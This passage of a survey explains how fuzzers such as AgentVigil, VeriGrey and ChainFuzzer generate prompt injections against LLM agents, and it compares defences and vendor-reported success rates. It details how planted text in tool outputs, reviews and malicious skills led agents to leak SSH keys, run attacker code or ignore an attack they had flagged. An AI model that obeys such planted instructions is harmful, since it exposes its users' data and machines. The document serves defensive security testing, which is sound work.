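In the paper's main result, AgentVigil nearly doubled the success rate of the handwritten attacks. On AgentDojo, however, 25 of the 33 percentage points gained came from the starting templates and only eight from fuzzing. On VWA-adv, fuzzing accounted for 16 of the 34 points gained. As with GPTFuzzer and PROMPTFUZZ, much of the success depended on attacks that people had already written.

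The 70% on VWA-adv is also the share of tasks that at least one template broke during the campaign. An attacker who kept only the five best templates would have broken 60%. Even that figure counts a task as broken if any of the five worked, so the success rate with a single attempt per task would be lower.

Some of the increase during the campaign may be luck, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs and repeating the starting templates would probably have broken a few more pairs. The best evidence that the search helped is an ablation study on AgentDojo. When the researchers chose seeds at random and dropped the scoring, the success rate rose much more slowly. When they kept the search but started from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, progress stopped after about four rounds, so the fuzzer evidently needed good seeds too.

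### Other models and defences

The researchers next took the five best templates from each campaign and tried them on the reserved tasks, without any more fuzzing.

| Benchmark | Backend model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used for fuzzing) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
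| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (used for fuzzing) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The templates transferred well to new tasks. On o3-mini, the success rate fell only from 71% to 65%, even though the user requests and the attacker's goals were probably all new. An attacker could therefore develop templates on one set of tasks and reuse them on others.

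AgentVigil's templates transferred less reliably to other models. In three of the six tests on a new model, they did worse than the handwritten attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did worse on both benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simple prompts. A low success rate with borrowed prompts therefore doesn't show that an agent is secure, and testers have to run the fuzzer's search again on the agent's own backend model.

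AgentVigil's lead also depends on which handwritten attack it is compared with. On a newer release of o3-mini, AgentVigil succeeded on 76% of the reserved pairs. AgentDojo's own attack succeeded on 49%, and attacks from two other research projects succeeded on 39% and 11%, so the lead ranges from 27 to 65 percentage points.

The tests against defences are less informative because Wang and colleagues didn't let the fuzzer adapt. They reused templates developed against an undefended agent, with each defence switched on. On o3-mini, a classifier that looks for injected instructions cut AgentVigil's success rate from 71% to 25%. Marking the boundaries of tool outputs and telling the model to ignore instructions inside them cut it to 49%. Repeating the user's request after every tool call worked best, cutting it to 12%, lower than the 21% for the handwritten attacks. On VWA-adv, the three defences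 cut the rate from 60% to around 30%, close to the result for the handwritten attacks.

An attacker who knew about a defence could run the fuzzer against it, and the rates would probably rise again, as PROMPTFUZZ's did against the fine-tuned model. Debenedetti and colleagues expected repetition in particular to fail against an attack designed to defeat it, such as one that tells the model to ignore later instructions.

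The comparison also leaves out AgentDojo's strongest defence, which was incompatible with o3-mini. In this defence, the model chooses the tools it needs before reading any outside text. An assistant asked only to summarise mail then can't send any, whatever instructions the mail contains. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of their attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defence can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the task pairs, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

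For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues set up a local copy of an online shop and posted an attack as a customer review, which required only an ordinary customer account. The user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned fingerprints. The agent read the review and went to an address the attacker had chosen. The shop ran widely used software, but the agent was the standard one from a research benchmark, so the test is weak evidence of how a commercial shopping assistant would behave.

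Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments. The success rates are useful for comparing methods on the same model, but not for estimating the risk from a current agent. The limits of a yes-or-no signal apply to newer models too. VeriGrey compares its fuzzer with a black-box version to measure how much the extra information from tool calls helps.

### Cohen's fuzzer inside the browser

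A benchmark like AgentDojo gives the agent text from simulated tools, but a browser assistant reads real web pages, which may contain text invisible to people, HTML comments, or content that a script adds after the page loads. Some assistants may filter out part of this material, so a tester who pastes the page's text into a model would not test those filters or find ways around them.

Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, published in October 2025, describes a fuzzer that runs inside the browser. It works as follows:

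1. The fuzzer selects one of 248 page templates, such as a fake security alert. In 30% of tests it uses a random template unchanged. In the rest it favours templates that have worked before and has a language model rewrite the page.
2. It opens the page in a new tab. The page contains a link that the user has not asked the assistant to click, along with planted instructions to click it.
3. It activates the assistant, for example by requesting a summary.
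4. It watches for a click on the link, and records changes to the page, network requests and error messages.
5. It gives the rewriting model the results of the last five attempts, including anything the assistant said, and asks for a better version.

Past success raises a template's chance of being chosen only modestly. The fuzzer chooses template *i* with a probability proportional to *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*e*<sup>α*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>, where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its starting weight and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> its past success rate. The paper sets α to 2, so a template that worked half the time is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that never worked, if both have the same starting weight.

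This feedback is more informative than AgentVigil's because it includes the assistant's replies. If the assistant replies that it can't find the link, that shows it understood the instruction, and the fuzzer only needs to fix the page. In an early trial, Cohen added a rule to a simple agent that made it ignore commands in square brackets. The rule stopped those attacks until the fuzzer reworded the command without brackets.

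Cohen claims that watching for clicks produces no false positives, but an assistant can click a link without obeying the planted text. He mentions that some very simple agents clicked anything labelled as a button. A tester could check for this with a control page that has the same link but no hidden instructions.

The click test also misses attacks in which the assistant doesn't click anything. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant add a phishing link to its summary, the fuzzer records the attack as a failure, even though the user may click the link later. Cohen acknowledges this and suggests comparing the assistant's output with known violations, but that would bring back the errors of text-based judges.

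The paper's best-known result does not come from tests of real products. According to the abstract, every AI browser and extension tested blocked the simple attacks, but by the tenth iteration even the best tools failed in 58–74% of cases. Cohen labels the table of these figures "illustrative" and "projected", and writes that his test agent was an in-house simulation whose results don't reflect the security of any particular product. The table does not name the six browsers and extensions.

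The projection is inconsistent with the paper's formula, which puts the attacker's chance of success after *i* iterations at 1 − *e*<sup>−0.23*i*</sup>. The formula gives about 50% at the third iteration and 90% at the tenth, but the table lists 0–8% and 58–74% for those iterations.

Other numbers in the paper have similar problems. The abstract reports success rates of 73% for attacks on page summaries and 71% for attacks on question answering, but the section on these features describes no experiment that could have produced these rates. The paper also reports 5, 8 and 15 successes out of 100 in a comparison of rewriting models, which Cohen calls "illustrative". The fuzzer's design is still useful, and the tool is publicly available, but the paper provides no evidence about how often real AI browsers fail. The security company Trail of Bits, by contrast, reviewed an actual AI browser.

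The paper doesn't name Cohen's employer. He published the tool on a platform called BrowserTotal, and one of the example attacks uses a domain name containing "seraphic". Both suggest that he works for Seraphic Security, which sells browser protection. If so, he has a commercial interest in arguing that AI browsers need better defences.

### Reported success rates in 2025 and 2026

The best figures for current models come from the system cards that developers publish with new releases. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports how often an injection succeeds within a given number of attempts, which suits the threat model in which an attacker can practise. Some of the tests use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which also covers other developers' models.

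| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Same as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

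The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the last two rows. Only those two rows are directly comparable, and they show a clear improvement. On the same test, the best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5.

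The single-attempt success rate doesn't reliably predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The reported rate was 63%, probably because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and worked quickly in others. Testers who want to know how an agent holds up over many attempts therefore have to run them rather than estimate the result from the single-attempt rate.

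If attacks on real users worked as often as those in the benchmark, a thousand malicious emails would produce about two successful attacks on average, even at the single-attempt rate for Opus 5.

The setting can affect an attack's success more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in a graphical interface the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards lowered this only to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, it reports a success rate of 31.5% per attempt across 129 browser environments before safeguards, against an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour. The same model's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.5%.

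Anthropic reports that the attacker in its browser tests succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% with improved safeguards outside the model.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's tests of browser agents. The headline's "may have solved" is too optimistic. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of all scenarios. In practice, attackers look for situations the developer left out. The article also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

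Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But in coding and computer-use tests, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Resisting instructions hidden by a third party and refusing a user's harmful request are different skills, so testers need to check indirect and direct attacks separately.

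In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it resists injection better than any earlier Haiku model but less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of the remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Unit 42's advice to retest after changing models therefore also applies when switching to a cheaper one, especially if the agent operates a screen.

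Comparing developers is harder, because they don't report the same thing. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, based on known attacks on one type of target. Subtracting that score from one doesn't give a failure rate comparable to Anthropic's, because only Anthropic's attacker adapted. Google and Meta published no such figure in their cards. The Gray Swan results are the closest to a common scale, but the company whose models did best published them in its own system card.

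## A coding agent and a personal assistant, tested with tool traces: VeriGrey

A company that tests its own agent can record every tool the agent calls, which tells it more about a failed attack than the yes-or-no result AgentVigil uses. VeriGrey, a fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues presented in March 2026, uses this record much as AFL uses its record of jumps between code blocks. If a planted text makes the agent call its tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps the text and modifies it further, even if the attack failed.

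VeriGrey is meant for defenders, who can run the same user task as often as they like and decide what a hostile tool or web page returns. In the main example, a user asks Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent consults a security scanner through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker controls the scanner and plants instructions in its report.

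### Tool sequences in place of code coverage

Since code coverage often can't distinguish an agent's actions from one another, VeriGrey puts a wrapper around each tool. The wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and returns its result unchanged. In Python this takes one extra line at each place where the agent calls a tool. Someone has to find those places, though they are usually already marked in agents built on a common framework.

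The fuzzing loop then goes like this:

1. Make one seed for each of the attacker's goals by inserting the goal into a standard injection template. Run the agent on each seed and record the sequence of tools.
2. Pick a seed and decide how many variants to make. The seed earns one variant if it led to a tool that no earlier run had called, one if it led to a new transition (a tool directly following another for the first time), and one if the sequence as a whole was new.
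3. Have a language model rewrite the seed so that the attacker's goal looks like a necessary part of the user's own task.
4. Run the agent on the variant. If a hand-written check finds that the agent carried out the attacker's goal, save the variant as a finding.
5. If the attack failed but the sequence of tools is new, add the variant to the seed pool. Return to the second step until the budget runs out.

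GPTFuzzer did nearly the opposite and kept only successes. VeriGrey needs only one success per goal, so it puts its effort into promising failures.

An invented example shows how the scoring works. A user asks a mail assistant to summarize today's mail and create calendar entries for any meetings. An attacker wants the assistant to send a security code from the mailbox to an outside address. The attacker's starting prompt has no effect, and the agent calls `read_inbox` and then `create_event`. Five more runs follow.

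| Run | Tools called, in order | What is new | Variants earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox`, `create_event`, `create_event` | Transition, sequence | 2 |
| 2 | `read_inbox`, `search_mail`, `create_event` | Tool, transition, sequence | 3 |
| 3 | `read_inbox`, `search_mail`, `create_event`, `create_event` | Sequence | 1 |
| 4 | `read_inbox`, `create_event` | Nothing | Discarded |
| 5 | `read_inbox`, `search_mail`, `send_mail` | The code reaches the attacker | Saved as a finding |

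A black-box fuzzer that only checked the attacker's inbox would record the first four runs as identical failures. VeriGrey generates the most variants of run 2, where the agent began searching the mailbox for something it didn't need for the summary. Run 5 could easily be one of those variants.

Run 1 shows a weakness of the method. The agent may have created two calendar entries instead of one by chance, but VeriGrey still generates two variants of the prompt. Because VeriGrey runs each variant only once, it can't distinguish chance differences in the agent's behavior from effects of the planted text.

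A tester also has to decide when two tool calls count as the same. The paper describes a call's label as the tool's name together with its arguments. Taken literally, this would make an email with one changed word a new behaviour, so almost every run of a mail assistant would count as new. Comparing only names would make all shell commands look alike, which is a serious loss for a coding agent that does much of its work on the command line. A sensible compromise might be to compare file paths, recipients and commands but ignore message text.

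Some leaks, such as EchoLeak's image request, never appear in a tool trace. To catch such an attack, a tester would have to log the links in the agent's answers as well as its tool calls.

### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran 582 campaigns, one for each combination of two fuzzers, three backend models and the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated mail, chat, travel and banking. Each campaign ended after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if the agent had carried out all of the attacker's goals. Campaigns had 8.7 goals on average, so the limit allowed eleven or twelve runs per goal.

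The table gives the average share of goals that the agent carried out at least once in a campaign, first with a black-box fuzzer and then with VeriGrey.

| Environment | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 16.1% → 48.2% | 9.8% → 15.9% | 40.2% → 63.7% |
| Travel | 40.7% → 87.1% | 65.0% → 77.1% | 90.7% → 100% |
| Banking | 34.7% → 68.1% | 14.6% → 32.6% | 64.6% → 79.9% |
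| Slack | 78.1% → 100% | 78.1% → 90.5% | 100% → 100% |
| All user tasks | 37.7% → 70.7% | 36.8% → 47.4% | 67.6% → 81.7% |

The paper's abstract reports "33% additional efficacy" with GPT-4.1. This is the difference in percentage points between VeriGrey's 70.7% and the black-box fuzzer's 37.7%. In relative terms, VeriGrey reached 88% more goals.

The 70.7% is the share of goals reached at least once in a whole campaign, so it doesn't measure the chance that a single planted text will work. Twelve independent runs, each with a 10% chance of success, would reach a goal at least once 72% of the time. An attacker who gets only one try against a given user could therefore do much worse than 70.7%.

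The black-box fuzzer is also simpler than AgentVigil, the tool that inspired it. AgentVigil's code was not public when Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments, so they wrote their own version. It adds every variant to the seed pool and mutates each seed once, whereas AgentVigil scores its templates and reuses the good ones. The comparison therefore shows that VeriGrey beats a basic black-box search, but not by how much it would beat AgentVigil.

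The differences between the models are hard to interpret because, in each test, the same model ran the agent and rewrote the prompts. VeriGrey led by only 10.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have resisted the attacks better or written worse ones. With Qwen, an open-weight model, the black-box fuzzer already reached two thirds of the goals, which left less room for improvement.

VeriGrey also has an advantage over an outsider, because each campaign keeps the user's task fixed and the fuzzer fits its prompts to that task. AgentVigil's researchers looked for templates that would work on many tasks and then tried them on new ones, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test for VeriGrey. Someone who plants text in a public product review doesn't know what the next reader will ask an agent to do, but the operator of a security scanner has a much better idea, since people run it for a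 narrow purpose.

### The mutation did more than the feedback

The researchers then switched off one part of VeriGrey at a time, again using GPT-4.1. AgentDojo sorts the attacker's goals into easy, medium and hard by how many steps they take and how sensitive the action is.

| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Without feedback from tool calls | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
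| Without the link to the user's task | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Black-box fuzzer | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

Removing the feedback, which gives the method its name, caused a drop of 11.1 percentage points. Removing the mutation's link to the user's task caused a drop of 25.8 points according to the paper, although the percentages it prints differ by 26.7. By either figure, removing this link had more than twice the effect of removing the feedback.

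The black-box fuzzer has neither the mutation nor the feedback, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The mutation alone raises the result by about 22 points, the feedback alone by about six, and the two together by 33. An outside tester who can guess what the user will ask could use the same kind of mutation without seeing any tool calls, so about two thirds of VeriGrey's lead doesn't depend on access to the agent's internals.

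The case for greybox testing is much stronger on the hard goals. There the feedback alone adds two points and the mutation alone adds ten, but together they add 32. To reach a hard goal, the attack seems to need the agent to accept the planted instruction and then find a series of tool calls that carries it out. The trace contains little progress to build on if the agent never accepts the instruction, and a fuzzer without the trace can't detect a near miss when the agent accepts it but fails halfway. Zhang and colleagues add that rewarding new tools favours prompts that lead to long sequences of calls, which hard goals usually need.

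The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, because the full version of VeriGrey achieved a smaller share of the medium goals than of the hard ones.

### Defences under a fuzzer that keeps searching

To test defences, the researchers used a random third of AgentDojo, with 31 user tasks, and kept GPT-4.1 as the backend model. The fuzzer searched for attacks with each defence switched on, whereas Wang and colleagues had reused templates that AgentVigil developed against an undefended agent.

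| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Goals reached by the black-box fuzzer | Goals reached by VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool output and tell the model to ignore instructions in it | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
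| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request, the most effective defence in AgentVigil's AgentDojo tests, made hardly any difference against VeriGrey. Debenedetti and colleagues had predicted much the same for attacks designed to defeat this defence. This is probably because reminding the agent of the user's task does little against text presented as serving that task.

A company that tested this defence only with the black-box fuzzer would have seen the attack success rate fall from 41.2% to 17.4% and might have been satisfied with the defence.

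The classifier stopped many attacks, but it also lowered the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 85.0% to 50.4%. It checks each tool's output and ends the run if it flags an injection, so every false alarm leaves the user's task unfinished. Zhang and colleagues tested only one small classifier from 2024, and a newer one might raise fewer false alarms. Even so, the drop shows why guardrail tests need to include ordinary tasks.

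The tool filter restricts the agent to tools that the model picked before reading any outside text. It cut the share of goals VeriGrey achieved from 69.7% to 17.4% and lowered task completion in normal use by only 3.3 percentage points, beating the classifier on both measures. The attacks that still succeed probably come mostly from cases where the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's.

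The filter did much less to protect the user's own work. Under attack by VeriGrey, the agent completed 42.2% of user tasks without a defence and 48.8% with the filter on. An attacker who can't steal anything may still divert the agent enough that it fails the user's task.

### Gemini CLI and the unrestricted command line

Because AgentDojo's agents are simple and their mailboxes are simulated, Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, which reads and changes real files and runs commands on the user's computer. They used a real bug report from Django, a widely used web framework, and asked the agent to write a fix and then run a security scanner, which returned the planted text.

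The researchers wrote ten goals for the attacker before the experiment. The five easy ones included sending the contents of a secret file to a web address, replacing passwords in the project and planting a false entry in the agent's memory. The five hard ones involved files or settings outside the project folder, such as the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Each fuzzer was limited to 50 runs per group because running Gemini CLI costs much more than running an AgentDojo agent.

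VeriGrey reached nine of the ten goals, and the black-box fuzzer reached six. Both reached all the easy goals, but VeriGrey reached four of the hard ones and the black-box fuzzer reached one.

These attacks also depended on an ordinary software flaw. Many of Gemini CLI's file tools work only inside the project folder, but its command-line tool has no such limit, so the agent can use it to open files elsewhere. Developers can fix this in code, for instance by running commands in a sandbox that contains only the project, and the fix would work however persuasive the planted text is.

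The theft of the SSH keys shows how the feedback helps a fuzzer identify promising failures. Gemini CLI twice accepted the planted instruction and tried to carry it out, as its reasoning text confirms, but failed. It used a different shell command each time, and a later attempt succeeded. A fuzzer using only the outcome could not have distinguished the two failed attempts from ones the agent had ignored.

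No attack achieved the tenth goal, which was to set up a scheduled job that repeatedly downloads and runs a program. The agent would first have had to install the scheduling software, and none of the prompts got it to do that. In one run, however, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program. This counted as a failed attack because there was no scheduled job, although most users would consider running the attacker's program harmful in itself. AgentDojo's hotel task had the same problem.

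Ten goals are too few for a precise comparison. The two fuzzers differed on three of them, and VeriGrey reached all three. If the tools were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in eight. Luck can also affect individual results, as the test of the tool filter shows. With the filter on, VeriGrey reached five goals and the black-box fuzzer reached three, including one it had missed with the filter off. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attack, so the black-box fuzzer's search was probably luckier the second time.

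The settings also favoured the attacker. Gemini CLI could take any action without asking permission, and the user's request ensured that it would read the hostile report. The researchers ran it in a disposable container, which protected their own machines but did not restrict the agent inside. A developer who approves each command might notice one that reads SSH keys during a bug fix, if they read carefully. The results are therefore most relevant to people who let a coding agent work unattended.

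The agent produced a patch in every run, with or without the filter. That is weaker evidence of normal performance than AgentDojo's task checks, because the request included an instruction not to test the solution and the researchers don't report how many patches fixed the bug.

### OpenClaw and malicious skills

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, each consisting of a script and a plain-language description that tells the agent when and how to use it. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub. The registry's second most downloaded skill lets the agent find and install new skills itself, so the agent may follow a skill's description before the user has seen it.

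Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) cites an audit that classified 12% of the skills on OpenClaw's marketplace as malicious. Existing scanners read a skill's files and flag suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues instead examined what the agent does once it has a malicious skill.

The researchers collected 74 skills that scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible prompt injections, and chose ten whose harmful behaviour would show up in the agent's actions. Eight were meant to make the agent install a malicious package. The researchers wrote a check for each skill and ran OpenClaw with the three models most popular among its users.

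| Backend model | Original skills that worked | Skills that worked after mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For this test, the researchers extended VeriGrey with an agent that converses with OpenClaw and uses the fuzzer when it needs new variants. The agent rewrote the skills' descriptions so that the harmful step seemed to be part of each skill's stated purpose, and it could run OpenClaw up to 20 times per skill.

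The results for the original skills may overstate OpenClaw's safety. It resisted nine of the ten with every model, but the attackers who wrote them may not have tested them against these models. An attacker who does, and can make 20 attempts, would probably get most of them to work. The PROMPTFUZZ experiment showed a similar risk in checking a model only against old attacks.

In one case, OpenClaw's output identified the skill's description as a likely attack, but the agent kept running commands without waiting for the user and eventually ran the attacker's. Asking the model whether the skill was dangerous would have given a tester the right answer but little information about what the agent would do.

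The exact counts deserve little weight. The researchers chose the ten skills because their effects were easy to observe, and most of the skills attempt the same kind of harm. Even if the skills were a random sample, eight successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%, which is too imprecise to rank the three models. A rewritten skill also counted as a success if it worked once in up to 20 runs, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs for the originals, so part of the increase may come from repetition alone.

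The study also leaves open whether the scanners would have flagged the rewritten skills. A registry that relies on scanning would need to know this, because an attacker has to get past the scanner before the agent reads the description. VeriGrey's output would be useful for testing the scanners.

### Retired models and silent replacements

Most of the systems in these experiments are being retired or have newer successors. In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced that Google would replace Gemini CLI with a new agent, Antigravity CLI, and that Gemini CLI would stop serving most individual users on 18 June 2026. Companies with an enterprise licence and people who pay through an API key kept their access. Antigravity CLI retains features such as skills and extensions but is built on a different foundation, so VeriGrey's result of nine out of ten on Gemini CLI doesn't apply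 to it.

The GPT-4.1 results will also soon be out of date. OpenAI lists the model for shutdown on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. GPT-5.2, which ran one of the OpenClaw tests, is not on the shutdown list, but OpenAI is already moving users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic has released several successors to Opus 4.6. Nobody has reported a VeriGrey campaign on these newer models. Better models may well lower the success rates, but the comparison between fuzzer versions and the gap in Gemini CLI's folder limits depend less on the model.

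A provider can replace a model without any action by the application's developer. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The notice warns of changes in how the models call functions, the behaviour that VeriGrey records. A team that had fuzzed an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash in November would have to run the campaigns again in December, even if the agent's code had not changed.

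## Workflows of several tools: ChainFuzzer

An agent can run an attacker's code even if each of its tools works as intended. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but nobody has checked the file, so whoever wrote it can run code on the agent's machine.

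A tester who examined the four tools separately would probably find nothing to fix, and AgentFuzz can miss such cases too. *AGATE* (2026), a paper about defending agents, calls these cases compositional attacks. Each operation can be legitimate on its own, and whether the combination crosses a protected boundary depends on the order of the operations, their arguments and what the user authorised. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that tests of a single exchange underestimate the risk, because many failures appear only after several tool calls and changes to stored data.

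The harm does not have to involve code. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a database tool that handles confidential data and a planning tool that has only the weaker access controls for internal data. Each tool works correctly on its own. If the agent passes the first tool's results to the second, confidential data reaches a tool without the required controls, although no data leaves the organisation.

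ChainFuzzer, which a team at Sun Yat-sen University published in March 2026, searches the code of an agent's tools for call orders that could be dangerous, then tries to make the agent follow them. VeriGrey instead runs the agent first, then checks whether it called its tools in a new order.

### Working backwards from the sink

An agent with 50 tools can call four different tools in more than five million sequences, so trying them all would take far too long. ChainFuzzer therefore starts at the end of the chain and looks for tools that contain a sink, such as a function that runs commands. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence what reaches the sink, so it excludes a tool that always runs the same command.

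Next, it looks for tools that could feed the sink, then for tools that could feed those. It links two tools in either of these cases:

- The earlier tool returns something that the later one accepts. A search tool returns a web address, for example, and a download tool takes one.
- The earlier tool stores something that the later one reads or runs. In the patch example, the saved file links the tool that writes it to the tool that runs it.

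The second kind of link is easy to overlook because the two tools never exchange the content directly. An agent may also write a file or database record long before using it.

These rules produce many chains that no user would need. A tool that summarises documents and a tool that creates database indexes both handle text, so their inputs and outputs are compatible, but hardly any task requires using one after the other. ChainFuzzer uses GPT-4o to discard such chains.

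The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand, ten from each application they tested. Of the 740 links in these chains, 714 were real (96.49%), and in 183 of the chains (91.50%) every link was real. These figures measure only precision. The researchers did not estimate how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed, and the filter may have removed some. A chain that GPT-4o classifies as implausible may still be useful in an attack, because a malicious user has good reason to combine tools in ways that no ordinary task would.

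### Repairing the prompt

The agent will not necessarily follow a known dangerous chain, because the model chooses which tools to call. ChainFuzzer therefore uses GPT-4o to write a request that leads the agent through the chain step by step. It then runs the agent and records the model's reasoning, each tool call with its arguments, the result and any error.

If the agent leaves the chain, GPT-4o compares this trace with the intended sequence and identifies the cause. The agent may have skipped a step, chosen a different tool, stopped to ask for permission or passed an argument in the wrong format. ChainFuzzer then edits only the part of the prompt that caused the failure. For instance, if the agent tried to run a file that did not exist, the new prompt tells it to write the file first.

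The repairs continue until the agent follows the whole chain in five consecutive runs or the budget runs out. This is a modest standard, because a prompt that works 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing.

The researchers measured the effect of the repair by running the prompts for the 200 sampled chains ten times each. The agent followed the intended chain in 27.05% of runs before repair and 95.45% afterwards. The share of prompts that worked five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%.

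A reliable prompt makes the later security test much easier to interpret. Without one, a tester who sees no harmful effect cannot tell whether the application blocked the payload or the agent took a different path and never reached the sink.

ChainFuzzer's prompts spell out the steps in order, which few users would do, so the 95.45% does not estimate how often agents follow dangerous chains in normal use. If a user just asks for a patch, the agent might read the bug report and write the fix itself.

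### Counting the 365 vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications and frameworks, including AutoGPT, LangFlow and OpenClaw, with GPT-5.1 as the backend model. These applications and frameworks had 998 tools, of which 199 contained a sink that the tool's input could influence. ChainFuzzer built 2,388 candidate chains ending at these 199 tools and found stable prompts for 2,213 of the chains. It then put a harmful payload into each chain and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. According to the paper, 302 of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

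The oracle depends on the type of sink. For code, database queries and templates, ChainFuzzer has to observe an effect, such as a query that returns extra rows. For web requests, the request must go to a test address that outsiders should not be able to reach, such as one on the internal network. For operating-system commands, text influenced by the payload only has to reach the function that runs them, even if the command then fails. A third of the findings, 121, are of this last type, so they rest on weaker evidence than the others.

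Guardrail-aware mutation of the payloads raised the share of successful trials from 18.2% to 88.6%.

The full experiment took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for). ChainFuzzer found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens. On average, it found the first vulnerability in an application after about 19 minutes.

The token count looks low at about 512 tokens per tool call, given that an agent with 50 tools usually sends the model a description of every tool each time it asks for the next step. The total may leave out some of the tokens that the tested applications used, so a team planning a similar campaign should do a trial run before basing a budget on this figure.

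*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* cites the ratio of 302 to 63 as an almost five times higher incidence of flaws that involve several tools. But the ratio depends heavily on how one counts. There are 365 findings and only 199 tools with a usable sink, so many findings must end at the same tools. If ten chains lead to one command tool, a tester could report ten vulnerabilities or one. Wu and colleagues call their findings unique without defining the term. The ratio may therefore reflect the number of routes to dangerous tools more than the number of separate defects in the applications.

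Removing chain extraction left 63 findings, the same as the number of single-tool flaws. This follows almost by definition, because a fuzzer that can't build chains can't confirm flaws that need them. Removing prompt repair left 96 findings, which is better evidence that the removed component matters, because the chains were still available.

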